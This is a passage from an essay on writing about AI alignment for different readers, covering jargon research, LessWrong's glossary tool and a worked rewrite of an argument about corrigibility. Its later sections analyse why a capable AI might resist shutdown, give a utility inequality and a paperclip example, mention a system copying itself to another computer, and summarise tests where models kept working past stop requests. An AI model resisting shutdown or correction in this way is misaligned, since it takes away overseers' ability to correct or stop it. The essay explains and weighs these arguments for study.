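A text that combines vocabulary from two fields can lose more readers. Field also asked about empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training examples. Of these AI experts, 43 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so 57 percent knew at least a little about it, compared with 37 percent for instrumental convergence. If knowing one term were independent of knowing the other, about 21 percent would know at least a little about both. There is less reason here to expect the true figure to be near its maximum of 37 percent, because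 people don't usually learn the two concepts from the same texts.

### What these researchers liked to read

A writer can know which terms readers lack without knowing what kind of text they will tolerate. According to Field, Vael Gates, who also interviewed AI researchers about risk, found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material written for their own field to philosophical material.

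The finding comes from a small pilot study in 2022. Gates and a colleague asked 28 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or two similar conferences to go through eight short introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Their favorite was the opening of "More Is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They gave their lowest ratings to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI, and also rated poorly an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with deep learning. People who already worried about AI tended to like both the talk and the essay.

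In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for the views of AI researchers, and some disliked the philosophy, the speculation or the emphasis on fears. A writer might conclude that such readers would like the same argument better with more experiments and fewer thought experiments.

But the texts didn't make the same argument. One reader of the results objected that some of the better-liked pieces were less insistent about existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith were perhaps the most direct about it. The researchers may have preferred Steinhardt's posts partly because the posts made more modest claims, which are easier to agree with. This is hard to rule out because the overall ranking counts agreement in a text's favor. Steinhardt's posts were also rated the most informative, so modesty may not be the whole explanation.

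The same 28 people read all eight pieces in a set order, so the early pieces may have affected their reactions to the later ones. The study is also four years old, and what seemed speculative to a machine learning researcher in 2022 may not seem so now. The study gives writers good reason to find an example from the reader's own field, but not to weaken the conclusion.

### Alignment researchers don't all know the same things

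The safety researchers in Field's sample knew the alignment terms better than the other respondents, but were less familiar with some machine learning concepts. This was especially true of harder ones such as Markov random fields, which represent how variables depend on their neighbors in a network. However, safety researchers made up only 9.3 percent of respondents, which would fit 8 people out of 86 who gave their occupation, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The result gives machine learning researchers a reason to check whether an alignment audience knows a technical term before using it, but it is weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

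Alignment researchers can't rely on a common background with each other either. A 2023 post addressed to people in the field argued that they have no shared basics, because the field is still "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no set of assumptions that everyone accepts. Biologists can tell someone who rejects evolution to go and read a textbook. Alignment researchers have several competing approaches, some of which contradict each other, and many of the people who disagree have read the same Sequences. The post therefore told writers to be ready to explain things so basic that doing so would normally seem condescending. It made an exception for small groups that already share assumptions. (Its author later added a note admitting that the post itself had problems with clarity.)

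Some of what the post describes is disagreement, which more explanation won't necessarily resolve. Two researchers who have read the same essay and drawn opposite conclusions don't need its terms defined. The post's advice is still sound for a writer who treats a conclusion popular among close colleagues as settled across the whole field.

Forum users may also have read less of the canon than writers assume. LessWrong's *Surveys* lists polls of the forum's users going back to 2009, including one from 2019 on their technical background. In the unofficial survey for 2024, 270 people said how much of the Sequences they had read. Only 41 percent had read all or nearly all, and another 14 percent about three quarters. Eight people had never heard of them. These respondents were probably keener than the average visitor, since more than a quarter had written a post that reached the front page. Some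 regulars who follow a link to one of the Sequences will therefore be reading its argument for the first time.

Even the word "alignment" can mislead a colleague. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety field from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's worries about existential risk to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five technical problems, including scalable oversight and reward hacking (a system scoring well on its training measure without doing what its designers wanted). Researchers now often treat alignment as a property they can check with benchmarks and red-teaming. If a writer claims a method "improves alignment", one colleague may think of a better test score and another of a system whose goals will stay safe when it becomes much more capable. Both know the word, so neither is likely to ask what the writer meant.

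### Newcomers and outsiders

People who are new to alignment differ a lot in background, partly because they arrive by different routes. Of about 40 respondents to the 2024 survey who had been in the LessWrong community for a year or less, nine had come through the blog Astral Codex Ten or its predecessor, and eight through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction by Yudkowsky. A reader who arrives through the fan fiction has probably met Bayes's theorem but may know nothing about neural networks. An engineer who starts reading about alignment after a few years of training models is likely to have the opposite problem. A writer who knows only that the readers are beginners therefore knows very little about which steps to include.

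Gao's polls of the American public give a rough idea of what writers shouldn't assume outsiders know. Gao used an online polling service that weights answers to match the population. Thirty-six percent of respondents knew that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is an entrepreneur, and only 7 percent knew who Geoffrey Hinton is. Alignment writers like to mention that Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, is worried about AI. Most of the public would need to hear about the prize before his name meant anything to them. Lawyers and biologists would presumably do better than the general public, but these polls don't show by how much.

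Many outsiders already worry about AI. When Gao asked about particular risks, 57 percent of respondents were worried about losing control of AI, about as many as were worried about jobs and wages. In another poll, only 35 percent thought that superhuman AI would ever be possible, up from 25 percent about half a year earlier. If the two groups of respondents were similar, at least a fifth of the public worries about losing control of AI without being convinced that superhuman AI can exist. Those people must be picturing something other than the system in the sample sentence, which resists shutdown because it is so capable. A writer who opens with "loss of control" may get their agreement at once and still need to explain what the phrase means.

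Such figures go out of date quickly and depend on the question asked. A December 2025 post on LessWrong's list puts awareness of existential risk from AI at 24 percent of Americans, far below Gao's 57 percent for a related worry. The post's title uses the abbreviation "xrisk", which most of the other 76 percent have presumably never seen.

### Profiling one reader

Surveys help a writer make a first guess about a group. For a draft, it is better to choose one real person from the group and write down what they read, which terms they use themselves and what they would dispute. This usually takes an hour or less.

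Suppose the reader is a researcher who works on making image classifiers harder to fool. The reference lists of her last two papers show what she reads. If they include nothing on long-term risks from AI, the writer should assume she hasn't come across the argument about shutdown, even if she has seen news coverage of those risks.

Her papers also show which terms she uses without explaining them. They are better evidence than her answer to whether she knows a term, because they show what she means by it. She may use "optimizer" often and always mean the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, while in the sample sentence it means a system that searches for actions that serve its goals. If the writer assumes she knows the term and doesn't explain it, she could misread the sentence.

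If a term doesn't appear in the reader's work, the writer can ask her what it means, as Gao did. "What would you take 'corrigible' to mean?" takes ten seconds to answer, and her answer, right or wrong, helps the writer decide whether to explain the term. If the writer can't reach her, it is safer to assume that she doesn't know it.

Last, the writer can find out what the reader would dispute if she understood every word, by giving her the plain version of the sample sentence and asking where she objects. She might say that a trained network needn't have anything like a fixed goal, or that developers could simply train it to accept being switched off. These objections belong in a separate column from the unknown terms, because defining "utility function" won't answer either of them.

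## Finding undefined terms and deciding what to do with each

Terms of art, which are words or phrases with a special meaning inside a field, are the easiest gaps to fix once a writer has a particular reader in mind. The writer marks every term in the draft, then defines each one, replaces it with plain words, links it to an explanation or cuts it. It is best to finish marking before deciding what to do with any of them, because a writer who does both at once will skip terms that feel obvious but may not be obvious to the reader.

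### Marking the terms

Phrases made of ordinary words are harder to spot than abbreviations and names of theories. *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents’ Use of Jargon*, a study of doctors' messages to patients, counted "out of pocket" as jargon because the three ordinary words together have a specific meaning in health care. "Reward hacking" is an example from alignment. The study also counted a term as undefined if the explanation came only later in the message. That is a good rule for drafts too, since readers get stuck at the first use.

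One study offers fairly encouraging evidence that experts can spot terms lay readers won't know, despite the curse of knowledge. Lalor, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Expert-Layperson Agreement in Identifying Jargon Terms in Electronic Health Record Notes*, gave 20 sentences from hospital records to 270 laypeople and to six experts who write definitions for a medical dictionary. On average, the laypeople marked 26 percent of the 325 candidate terms as ones they didn't know, while the experts marked 59 percent as ones they thought laypeople wouldn't know.

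The experts' high count seems reasonable for a dictionary meant for all the laypeople, because it has to cover terms that only a few of them don't know. Individual laypeople marked anywhere from 1 to 58 percent of the terms. When the team counted a term as jargon if at least 3 of the 270 laypeople had marked it, 59 percent qualified, and the experts had marked about 92 percent of those.

That figure slightly overstates the agreement, because the team chose the cutoff that gave the best match. The experts also had practice and written guidelines, which most writers lack. Still, deliberately looking for jargon seems to work much better than rereading a draft to see if it is clear. A writer with one reader in mind can mark terms as freely as the experts did, then unmark any that the reader uses in her own papers.

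### Define, replace, link or cut

What to do with a marked term depends mostly on how often it appears, whether the argument requires its exact meaning, and whether the reader will meet it again elsewhere. The choice is easy when all three factors favor the same option. A paper about whether AI systems will accept shutdown should define "corrigibility" at its first use and keep using the term. If a term appears only once and a looser phrase would do, the writer should use the looser phrase.

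When the answers conflict, the exact meaning should count most. A term that appears only once still needs a definition if the conclusion depends on its exact meaning. A writer who uses "utility function" twenty times but only means "goal" can write "goal" instead.

A link is enough for a term that readers can do without for now but may want to look up, such as the name of an idea that the text has already explained. Writers can cut a term that adds nothing for the intended readers. For example, a specialist might write that the standard model of an ideal agent is "Bayesian reinforcement learning, and more specifically, AIXI". AIXI is a particular mathematical model, and an introduction for lawyers can leave it out.

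Plain replacements need a second look, because some of them are still phrases that only insiders use. For *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) surveyed 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair. Only 11 percent understood the instruction to be "NPO" at 8 am. "NPO" abbreviates the Latin for "nothing by mouth", but a quarter of the respondents didn't understand the English phrase either. People don't normally call eating "taking something by mouth". The researchers suggest telling patients not to have anything to eat or drink.

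Forum writers often link a term when the reader needs its definition at once. In *Improving Electronic Health Record Note Comprehension With NoteAid*, Lalor, Woolf and Yu (2019) tested similar kinds of help on 97 online workers, who answered questions about passages from medical records. Those with no help got 83.1 percent right. Those who could search MedlinePlus, a medical reference site, got 84.9 percent, which is not significantly better. Those who saw the passages with definitions built in got 92.3 percent.

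The groups were small (41, 29 and 27 people). A link in a blog post would probably do better than MedlinePlus did, because it takes readers to the right page instead of giving them a whole site to search. But the team's explanation for the result applies to links too. Readers may not realize which term matters, or may wrongly think they already know it.

### What definitions don't fix

A well-known experiment seems to show that defining technical terms doesn't help readers. About 650 Americans read three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the others read plain versions. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020) gives an example: "This system works because of AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction." The plain version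 says that the programming steadies the robot and makes it more exact. Half of the jargon group could hold the mouse over a term to see a definition that used the same words as the plain version.

*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers rated paragraphs with jargon 4.57 on average for ease of reading, on a scale from 1 to 7, and paragraphs without it 5.27. Defining the jargon made no significant difference. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman and colleagues, 2020), by the same team, used the same participants. It found that people who had read the jargon were less interested in science and felt less qualified to discuss it, again whether or not they could see definitions. Shulman's explanation is that difficult words signal to people "that they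 don't belong", and that explaining the words doesn't remove the signal.

The experiment doesn't quite show that outsiders need plain words, or that defining every term does them little good. The team never tested whether people understood the paragraphs. The scale for ease of reading also included the statement "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me". Definitions can hardly change how readers respond to that, because a word they have just learned, such as "laparoscopy", should still feel unfamiliar. The definitions were also hidden until the reader looked for them, and the paragraphs had ten technical terms in three sentences, which is more than most writers use.

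Definitions did have a significant effect on people's support for the technologies, apparently a favorable one. Bullock and colleagues also estimate that jargon, by making the text harder to read and so making readers more resistant to it, raised the perceived risk of the technologies by only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

Definitions can improve readers' understanding. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of NoteAid in a Community Hospital Setting*, Lalor, Hu and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 174 patients and companions at a Massachusetts hospital to read passages from medical records with or without definitions. The definitions appeared only when the reader pointed at a term. People with definitions got 72.7 percent of the comprehension questions right, compared with 64.6 percent for people without them.

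These results are compatible, because a definition can help someone understand a text that still feels like hard work and seems meant for somebody else. Shulman's findings are a good reason to define fewer terms, but they don't justify leaving the necessary ones undefined. A writer addressing outsiders should replace most technical terms and define the one or two that the argument needs, preferably in the sentence that uses them, so nobody has to look for the definition.

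### How many unknown words a reader can take

A much-cited study by Hu and Nation (2000) suggested that people reading in a second language need to know 98 percent of the words in a text, or all but one in fifty, to understand it. But Kremmel, Indrarathne and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unknown Vocabulary Density and Reading Comprehension* that this figure comes from only 66 students in New Zealand.

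In *Lexical Coverage and Reading Comprehension Revisited*, Webb, Pellicer-Sánchez and Wang (2025) gave the story from that study to 94 advanced learners of English. Some read it intact, and others read versions in which invented words replaced 2, 5 or 10 percent of the text. All then answered 14 questions.

| Known words | Average score out of 14 | Readers who got at least 85% right |
|---|---|---|
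| 90% | 9.7 | 23% |
| 95% | 10.3 | 27% |
| 98% | 11.4 | 61% |
| 100% | 12.6 | 91% |

Average scores rose gradually, with no threshold at 98 percent, and the differences between the three altered versions weren't statistically significant. But readers who knew more of the words were much more likely to understand the story well. The percentages are rough because each group had only 22 to 28 people. Still, a writer who needs readers to follow an argument exactly should care more about the last column than about the averages.

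Counting unknown words makes the sample sentence look easier than it is. An educated newcomer has probably seen 95 percent of its words, all except "corrigibility". Webb and colleagues' readers answered about three quarters of the questions correctly at that level. The newcomer would do far worse, because knowing "utility" and "function" separately doesn't tell them what a utility function is. A story also gives readers plenty of context for guessing an invented word, whereas the sample sentence is almost entirely technical terms.

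### Familiar words with special meanings

Doctors use many ordinary words in special senses, and Gotlieb and colleagues' survey found that people often misunderstand them. While 96 percent knew that a negative cancer screening was good news, only 67 percent knew that "your nodes are positive" meant that the cancer had spread, and only 21 percent knew that an "impressive" X-ray was generally bad news. Only four people out of 215 knew that an "occult infection" is a hidden one, and more than four thought it had something to do with a curse.

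These people were well educated; 65 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. They had some sense of when they were guessing, since the more confident they were, the more likely they were to be right. But a patient who hears an X-ray called "impressive" has no particular reason to ask what the word means.

Alignment writing has several words like this. To a lawyer, an agent is someone who acts on another person's behalf and owes them loyalty. In alignment theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, and the worry is that it may not act on anyone's behalf. People who use AI products may think of a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. "Robustness" sounds like general sturdiness, but machine learning researchers usually mean that a system keeps performing well under some particular change, such as unusual inputs or deliberate attacks. A system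 could be robust in that sense and still reliably pursue the wrong goal. "Optimizer" and "alignment" can mislead even machine learning researchers, who already use both words in other technical senses.

Software that looks for rare words will miss all of these. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, measured how specific a word is to a field, using 12 million abstracts of academic papers and a large sample of Wikipedia. The score of a word t in a field f is

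log(P(t | f) / P(t)) / −log P(t, f)

The top of the fraction compares how common the word is in the field with how common it is overall, and the bottom scales the result. A word that is equally common everywhere scores 0, and the maximum is 1. "Power" scores −0.016 in pure mathematics, so mathematicians use the word slightly less than other people do. The team then had a language model suggest substitutes for each occurrence of the word, and used the substitutes to sort the occurrences into separate meanings. The mathematical meaning of "power" scores 0.186. In chemistry, "attack" scores −0.044 as a word, but 0.184 when it means the addition of atoms or molecules in a reaction.

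The team found that mathematics, technology, physics and economics often give common words special meanings. Alignment writers borrow heavily from computer science and economics, so they probably do the same.

One way to catch such words is to replace each one with its everyday meaning and check whether the sentence still means what the writer intended. "A capable agent will resist shutdown" fails this test, because it becomes "A capable representative will resist shutdown". Another way is to test the text on a reader from a different field. *Nine quick tips for efficient bioinformatics curriculum development and training* recommends asking such a reader to explain the material in their own words, and then having an expert check the explanation. Its example is "vector", which is a list of numbers to a mathematician and may be a mosquito to a biologist.

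Defining a familiar word may not be enough, because readers tend to slip back into its everyday meaning. One LessWrong commenter imagined a post that defines "chair" to mean "table" and later tells readers to put food on the chair, which would still confuse them. It is usually safer to change the word or add to it. "Goal-directed system" is clumsier than "agent", but readers won't take it to mean someone who represents a client, as a lawyer does. "Robust to unusual inputs" is only three words longer than "robust", and to write it the writer has to decide what the system is robust to.

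### Terms that specialists define differently

A specialist who knows a term may define it differently from the writer. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite default incentives to resist. Paul Christiano (2017), in a blog post with the same title, wants an AI that helps people in more ways, including to find and correct mistakes in how they built it and to "remain informed about the AI's behavior and avoid unpleasant surprises".

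Taken by itself, the first definition is about what the system does once people step in. The second also covers whether the system helps them notice that they need to. (Soares and colleagues do go on to add other requirements, such as not deceiving the programmers.)

Christiano argues that an AI that cares about what its overseer wants in the short term would end up corrigible, because the overseer wants to stay informed and in control. On that view, developers might get corrigibility from something they were already trying to build. A reader who learned the word from Christiano could understand every term in the sample sentence, "corrigibility will not come for free," and still take it as a claim about a different property from the one the writer meant.

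A writer should say what they mean by a contested term, even when writing for specialists, and use it that way throughout. A link to a definition isn't enough, because readers who already know the word have no reason to click on it.

### LessWrong's glossary tool

LessWrong users have wanted help with jargon since at least 2013, when Grumpy Hippo posted a request to the site's developers titled *Automatically link to (wiki) articles that explain jargon terms*. The request describes an invented newcomer, Grouchy Gary, who can't follow a post and concludes that the site is an echo chamber with bizarre ideas. It also suggests showing definitions when readers point at a term.

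LessWrong launched such a tool in November 2024 and announced it in *JargonBot Beta Test*. When an author with at least 100 karma (points from other users' votes) saved a draft or pressed a button, a language model picked out terms that readers might not know, wrote a short explanation of each and guessed which were worth including. The author could then approve, edit or ignore the explanations. By default, readers saw only the approved ones. The first use of a term appeared in light grey, and pointing at it showed the explanation, labelled as written by a person or an AI. Readers could also switch on unapproved explanations, after a warning that these were "AI slop".

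The tool therefore marked terms and wrote definitions, but left the decision to the author. Its designers had tuned it to skip words like "Bayesian", because explaining those would annoy regular readers, though newcomers are likely to need them explained. The designers acknowledged this in the announcement and hoped that a later version would adjust to each reader.

One user objected to AI text on anyone's posts without the author's consent, and argued that nobody takes responsibility for an explanation the author hasn't checked. Others complained about the quality of the explanations. The tool described "Bayesian reinforcement learning" as an approach that combines Bayesian inference with reinforcement learning, which doesn't help a reader who knows neither. It called an "ultracontribution" a mathematical object representing uncertainty over probability. One user noted that this explains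 what an ultracontribution is for, but not what it is. Another user found that the grey text made ordinary words look like technical terms.

An objection about privacy had the quickest effect. Some authors keep sensitive material in drafts and don't want a language model company to receive it. The team soon stopped the tool from processing drafts automatically and apologized for not having considered the problem.

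As of late 2026, LessWrong doesn't seem to have published any results on how many authors approve explanations or whether readers understand posts better with them. The hospital trial is a reason to expect some benefit, but experts wrote its definitions, for people with a fourth- to seventh-grade reading level. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so the complaints about quality probably matter less now. The complaint about responsibility is still just as valid, but an author can mostly address it by reading each explanation before approving it.

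### The case for keeping jargon

Specialists have good reasons to use technical terms with each other. A researcher who had to write out the plain version of the sample sentence every time would soon lose track of the argument. Plain words can also be less exact. "Willing to be switched off" is close to "corrigible", but it leaves out the willingness to let people change the system's goals.

Some people also value jargon as a warning. One fairly new LessWrong user wanted newcomers to be a little intimidated before replying to a post, because each term may stand for a complex concept with its own prerequisites. The user reasonably worried that someone who has read only a quick explanation may wrongly think they are ready to join the argument.

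But jargon doesn't reliably make people cautious. Rogers and Shulman (2025), in *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading*, discuss nine experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo, in which nearly 6,700 people rated complete or circular explanations of scientific phenomena, written in plain words or in jargon. As the title suggests, readers can find jargon satisfying when they shouldn't. Readers of the sample sentence may find "by instrumental convergence" satisfying in the same way.

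Plain wording seems to carry little risk. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* describes a study in which 1,192 people read a text with varying amounts of jargon, partly to check earlier findings that removing jargon has drawbacks. The study didn't reproduce those drawbacks, and readers of the plainer text rated the writer's integrity and goodwill higher. A plain warning such as "This post assumes you know what a utility function is" also helps newcomers see what they need to learn, which an unexplained "utility function" doesn't.

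Jargon may put off some researchers too. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, examined 21,486 papers about caves, a subject studied in several disciplines. Papers with a higher share of jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations. According to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021), none of the papers with more than 450 citations had any jargon in the title.

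This doesn't show that the jargon put people off. In *Jargon for Trouble*, Noichl (2021) found a similar pattern in philosophy and suggested that the share of jargon may simply measure specialization. A paper on an obscure cave crustacean needs many technical terms and has few potential readers, however well its author writes.

Lucy and colleagues' much larger study suggests that jargon does harm mainly outside the writer's own field. They looked at citations in the five years after publication, adjusting for factors such as the number of authors and how often other papers in the same journal were cited. The relationship between jargon and citation counts varied by field. In computer science, abstracts with more specialist words had fewer citations, while abstracts that more often used common words in special senses had more. But both kinds of jargon went with citations from a narrower range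 of fields, and for specialist words this was true in all 19 fields. These are correlations too, but they fit the idea that jargon works well enough among people who share it and keeps others out. A writer who wants only alignment researchers to read a post loses little by using their vocabulary.

### The four terms in the sample sentence

Suppose the sample sentence comes from a draft memo to a legislator's aide about whether developers will be able to shut down future AI systems. The aide knows none of the four terms. The rest of the memo discusses ways to make systems accept correction, so "corrigibility" comes up on every page, while the other three terms appear only in this sentence.

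| Term | Does the argument turn on its exact meaning? | Will the aide meet it again? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | No, it needs the reason behind the name | Probably, in other texts on AI risk | Give the reason, then link the name |
| Optimizer | No, being good at achieving goals is enough | Perhaps, but often in another sense | Replace with "AI system that is good at achieving its goals" |
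| Utility function | No, since the claim covers nearly any goal | Rarely | Replace with "goals" |
| Corrigibility | Yes, the whole memo is about it | Yes, throughout the memo | Define at first use and keep |

The passage might then read as follows, with a link on "instrumental convergence":

> An AI system that is good at achieving its goals will try to stop people from switching it off, almost whatever those goals are, because it can't achieve them once it is off. (Researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence.) So developers can't assume that a capable system will be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down.

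A writer addressing a machine learning researcher might keep "utility function" but would need to take more care with "optimizer". A reader who follows the debate between Soares and Christiano would need a more precise definition of "corrigible".

The aide can now understand every word of the passage, but it still has its skipped step, which no definition can supply.

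## Finding skipped steps and writing them out

To find skipped steps, a writer has to work backwards from the conclusion, because a word-by-word check catches undefined terms but misses a step that isn't on the page. The writer lists what must be true for the conclusion to follow, then does the same for each item the chosen reader doesn't already accept. The writer can stop when the reader would accept everything that is left. Read in reverse, the list gives the path from familiar ideas to new ones that *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* recommends.

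A writer can easily answer "what must be true?" too quickly, especially after believing the conclusion for years. One remedy is to imagine a sensible person who accepts every premise written so far but still rejects the conclusion. If the writer can think of a reason that person might have, a premise is missing. The line about the robot and the coffee fails this test, because someone who thinks robots follow orders could agree with it and still expect the robot to leave the switch alone.

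A second check is to ask of each premise whether the conclusion would still follow if that premise were false. If it would, the argument doesn't need the premise, and the writer can leave it out.

A writer could keep breaking an argument into smaller steps forever, so where to stop depends on the reader. The legislator's aide already accepts that people can switch computers off, so the writer doesn't need to argue for it. Other premises will remain in dispute however far back the writer goes, and the writer should either give evidence for them or openly present them as assumptions.

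### The premises of the sample sentence

The aide's memo concludes that developers can't count on a capable AI system letting people switch it off. This follows only if capable systems have some tendency to resist shutdown and making a system capable doesn't remove that tendency. The aide has no reason yet to believe either claim.

The sample sentence supports the tendency with "by instrumental convergence", which here means that a system can do more for its goals if it stays on. A sensible person could grant this and still expect the system to leave the switch alone. They might doubt that AI systems choose actions by their consequences at all. They might think the system wouldn't know about the switch or couldn't do anything about it, or that it would care more about following instructions than about finishing its task. Each doubt calls for another premise, and the full list has five:

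1. The system chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals.
2. It can do more for nearly any goal by staying on.
3. It knows that people can switch it off, and it can make that less likely.
4. It doesn't care enough about anything else, such as following instructions, to leave the switch alone.
5. Training a system to be capable doesn't by itself make it care enough.

Some algebra makes it clear what the first four contribute. Let p be the chance that people switch the system off if it leaves the switch alone, and q the chance if it interferes. Let U(on) and U(off) be the utility it expects from staying on and from being off. Let c be the cost of interfering, in the same units, including any value the system places on following instructions. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is (1 − p) × U(on) + p × U(off). If it interferes, its expected utility is (1 −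 q) × U(on) + q × U(off) − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that it does better by interfering when

(p − q) × (U(on) − U(off)) > c

The first premise is that the system makes this comparison. The second is that U(on) is greater than U(off), the third is that p is greater than q, and the fourth is that c is small enough. Instrumental convergence, understood as a claim about what would be useful, supports only the second.

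Suppose a system expects to make 1,000 more paperclips if it stays on and none if it doesn't. There is a 50 percent chance that someone will switch it off, and interfering with the switch would cut that to 10 percent. Interfering therefore gains it 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 paperclips on average. A system whose only goal is paperclips will interfere unless doing so would also lose it at least 400 paperclips. A system that would give up 500 paperclips to follow an instruction will leave the switch alone if told to, even though it would also make more paperclips by staying on.

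Much of the expert disagreement is about c, how much the agent minds interfering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or stop anyone from pressing it. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably stop anyone from pressing the button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has interfered, which amounts to setting c at zero. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, which should lower U(on) for an agent that minds doing harm. An agent that respects people's wishes would also dislike ignoring the request, which raises c.

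Writing the premises out also shows that the sample sentence claims more than its conclusion needs. The claim that a capable system *will* resist shutdown depends on the most disputed premise on the list, that the system cares too little about anything else. The memo can make its point by saying that developers can't count on the system to accept shutdown, which requires only that training for ability doesn't guarantee that the system cares enough about other things.

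| Premise | Would the aide accept it? | What the memo should do |
|---|---|---|
| The system chooses actions by how well they serve its goals | Perhaps not | Make it a condition, beginning "Suppose" |
| It can do more for nearly any goal by staying on | Yes, after an example | Give an example |
| It knows about the switch and can affect it | Probably, if it can use computers | Give an example |
| It doesn't care enough about anything else | No, and some experts wouldn't either | Leave the matter open |
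| Training for ability doesn't by itself make it care enough | Not without a reason | Give the reason and say what tests have found |

The first premise seems uncontroversial to people who have spent years working with utility functions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents maximize expected utility, but calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". He also notes that language models aren't particularly goal-directed by themselves, though developers can build them into systems that make and carry out plans.

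The last premise has serious arguments on both sides. Tarsney cites the orthogonality thesis in its favor, the idea that being good at choosing means to an end doesn't guarantee having any particular end. Thorstad points out that language models learn a great deal about human morality as they become more capable, so they are less likely than a simple game-playing program to misunderstand what people want. A defender of the premise can answer that a system may understand what people want without caring about it. A two-page memo can't settle this dispute, but its writer can tell readers that the conclusion depends on the premise.

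### Why "whatever its utility function" is too strong

The premise that staying on helps with nearly any goal has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose being off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the system choose among nine others. If the ten outcomes are assigned different utilities at random, being off is best one time in ten, so the system prefers to stay on under nine in ten of these utility functions. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of nine, the system would prefer it under 99 in 100. More options bring the share closer to 100 percent, but it never reaches 100, so the calculation doesn't show that a system would prefer to stay on whatever its goal.

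The calculation also depends on assigning the utilities at random. Tarsney makes a similar assumption in a much more general analysis, to represent complete ignorance of what an agent wants. He concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the idea that agents tend to seek power, but that it may not help much in predicting the behavior of agents whose goals are unknown, unless they have a good chance of getting near-absolute power. Developers don't pick goals at random, and those who want a corrigible system are aiming for an exception to this tendency.

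Thorstad criticizes another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, on similar grounds. Their model treats every reward function that fits a system's training as equally likely, however it ranks situations the system has never met. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if they have never seen one. How far AI systems generalize in this way from what they learn about shutdown is an empirical question, but treating those reward functions as equally likely settles it in advance.

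The word "will" has the same problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that systems have an incentive to avoid human override whatever their goals, but concedes that knowing the incentive's direction but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". In the inequality above, we would know that U(on) is greater than U(off), but not whether the difference outweighs c. The memo should therefore say that a system would have a reason to resist.

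### The rewritten passage

With the premises in order, and the terms treated as before, the passage for the aide might read:

> Suppose developers build an AI system that chooses its actions by how much it expects them to help with a goal, such as finding a company new customers. It can't find customers once it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. The same goes for nearly any other goal. A capable system would probably also know that people can switch it off, and it might be able to make that harder, for example by copying itself to another computer. If it cared enough about following instructions, it would let people switch it off anyway. But a system can become very good at finding customers without coming to care about following instructions. Developers therefore can't assume that a capable system will be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. In tests in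 2025 and 2026, AI systems usually stopped when testers clearly told them to, but some kept working.

The written-out version is about eight times as long as the sample sentence, but a critic can now point to the exact line they reject. That was difficult when the phrase "by instrumental convergence" stood in for the steps.

A writer who works backwards from the new version will find one more gap. The argument covers only shutdown, but the definition of "corrigible" also includes correction. The writer can either narrow the definition or add a sentence explaining that the system also has a reason to prevent people from changing its goal, because after the change it would stop working toward the old one.

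The sentence on tests is cautious because the evidence is mixed. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded work sessions and ran 63,000 tests by giving these sessions to seven models. Across three settings, the models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 percent of tests, and the highest rate for any one model was 11.7 percent. Rates were mostly higher when the models could not check who had sent the request. In an earlier experiment that Thorstad describes, the three most capable of thirteen models carried on past a shutdown warning at least 88 percent of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent or less for two of them, but only to 72 percent for the third.

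Carrying on with a task is also a weaker form of resistance than disabling a switch. Many of the models Biyani and colleagues tested issued the next command, and some explained that they had work to finish. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged self-preservation "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely self-preservation is.

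### How small losses add up

A reader has to follow about six steps to reach the conclusion of the rewritten passage. If 90 percent of readers get past each step, about 53 percent (0.9⁶) reach the end. At 80 percent per step, about 26 percent (0.8⁶) do. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a text can lose about half its readers even when no single step seems hard.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that getting past one step makes a reader neither more nor less likely to get past the next, but this isn't true of real readers. If the same tenth of readers failed at every step, 90 percent would reach the end, and if a different tenth failed at each step, only 40 percent would. The true figure is probably above 53 percent, because readers who know the subject tend to find all the steps easier.

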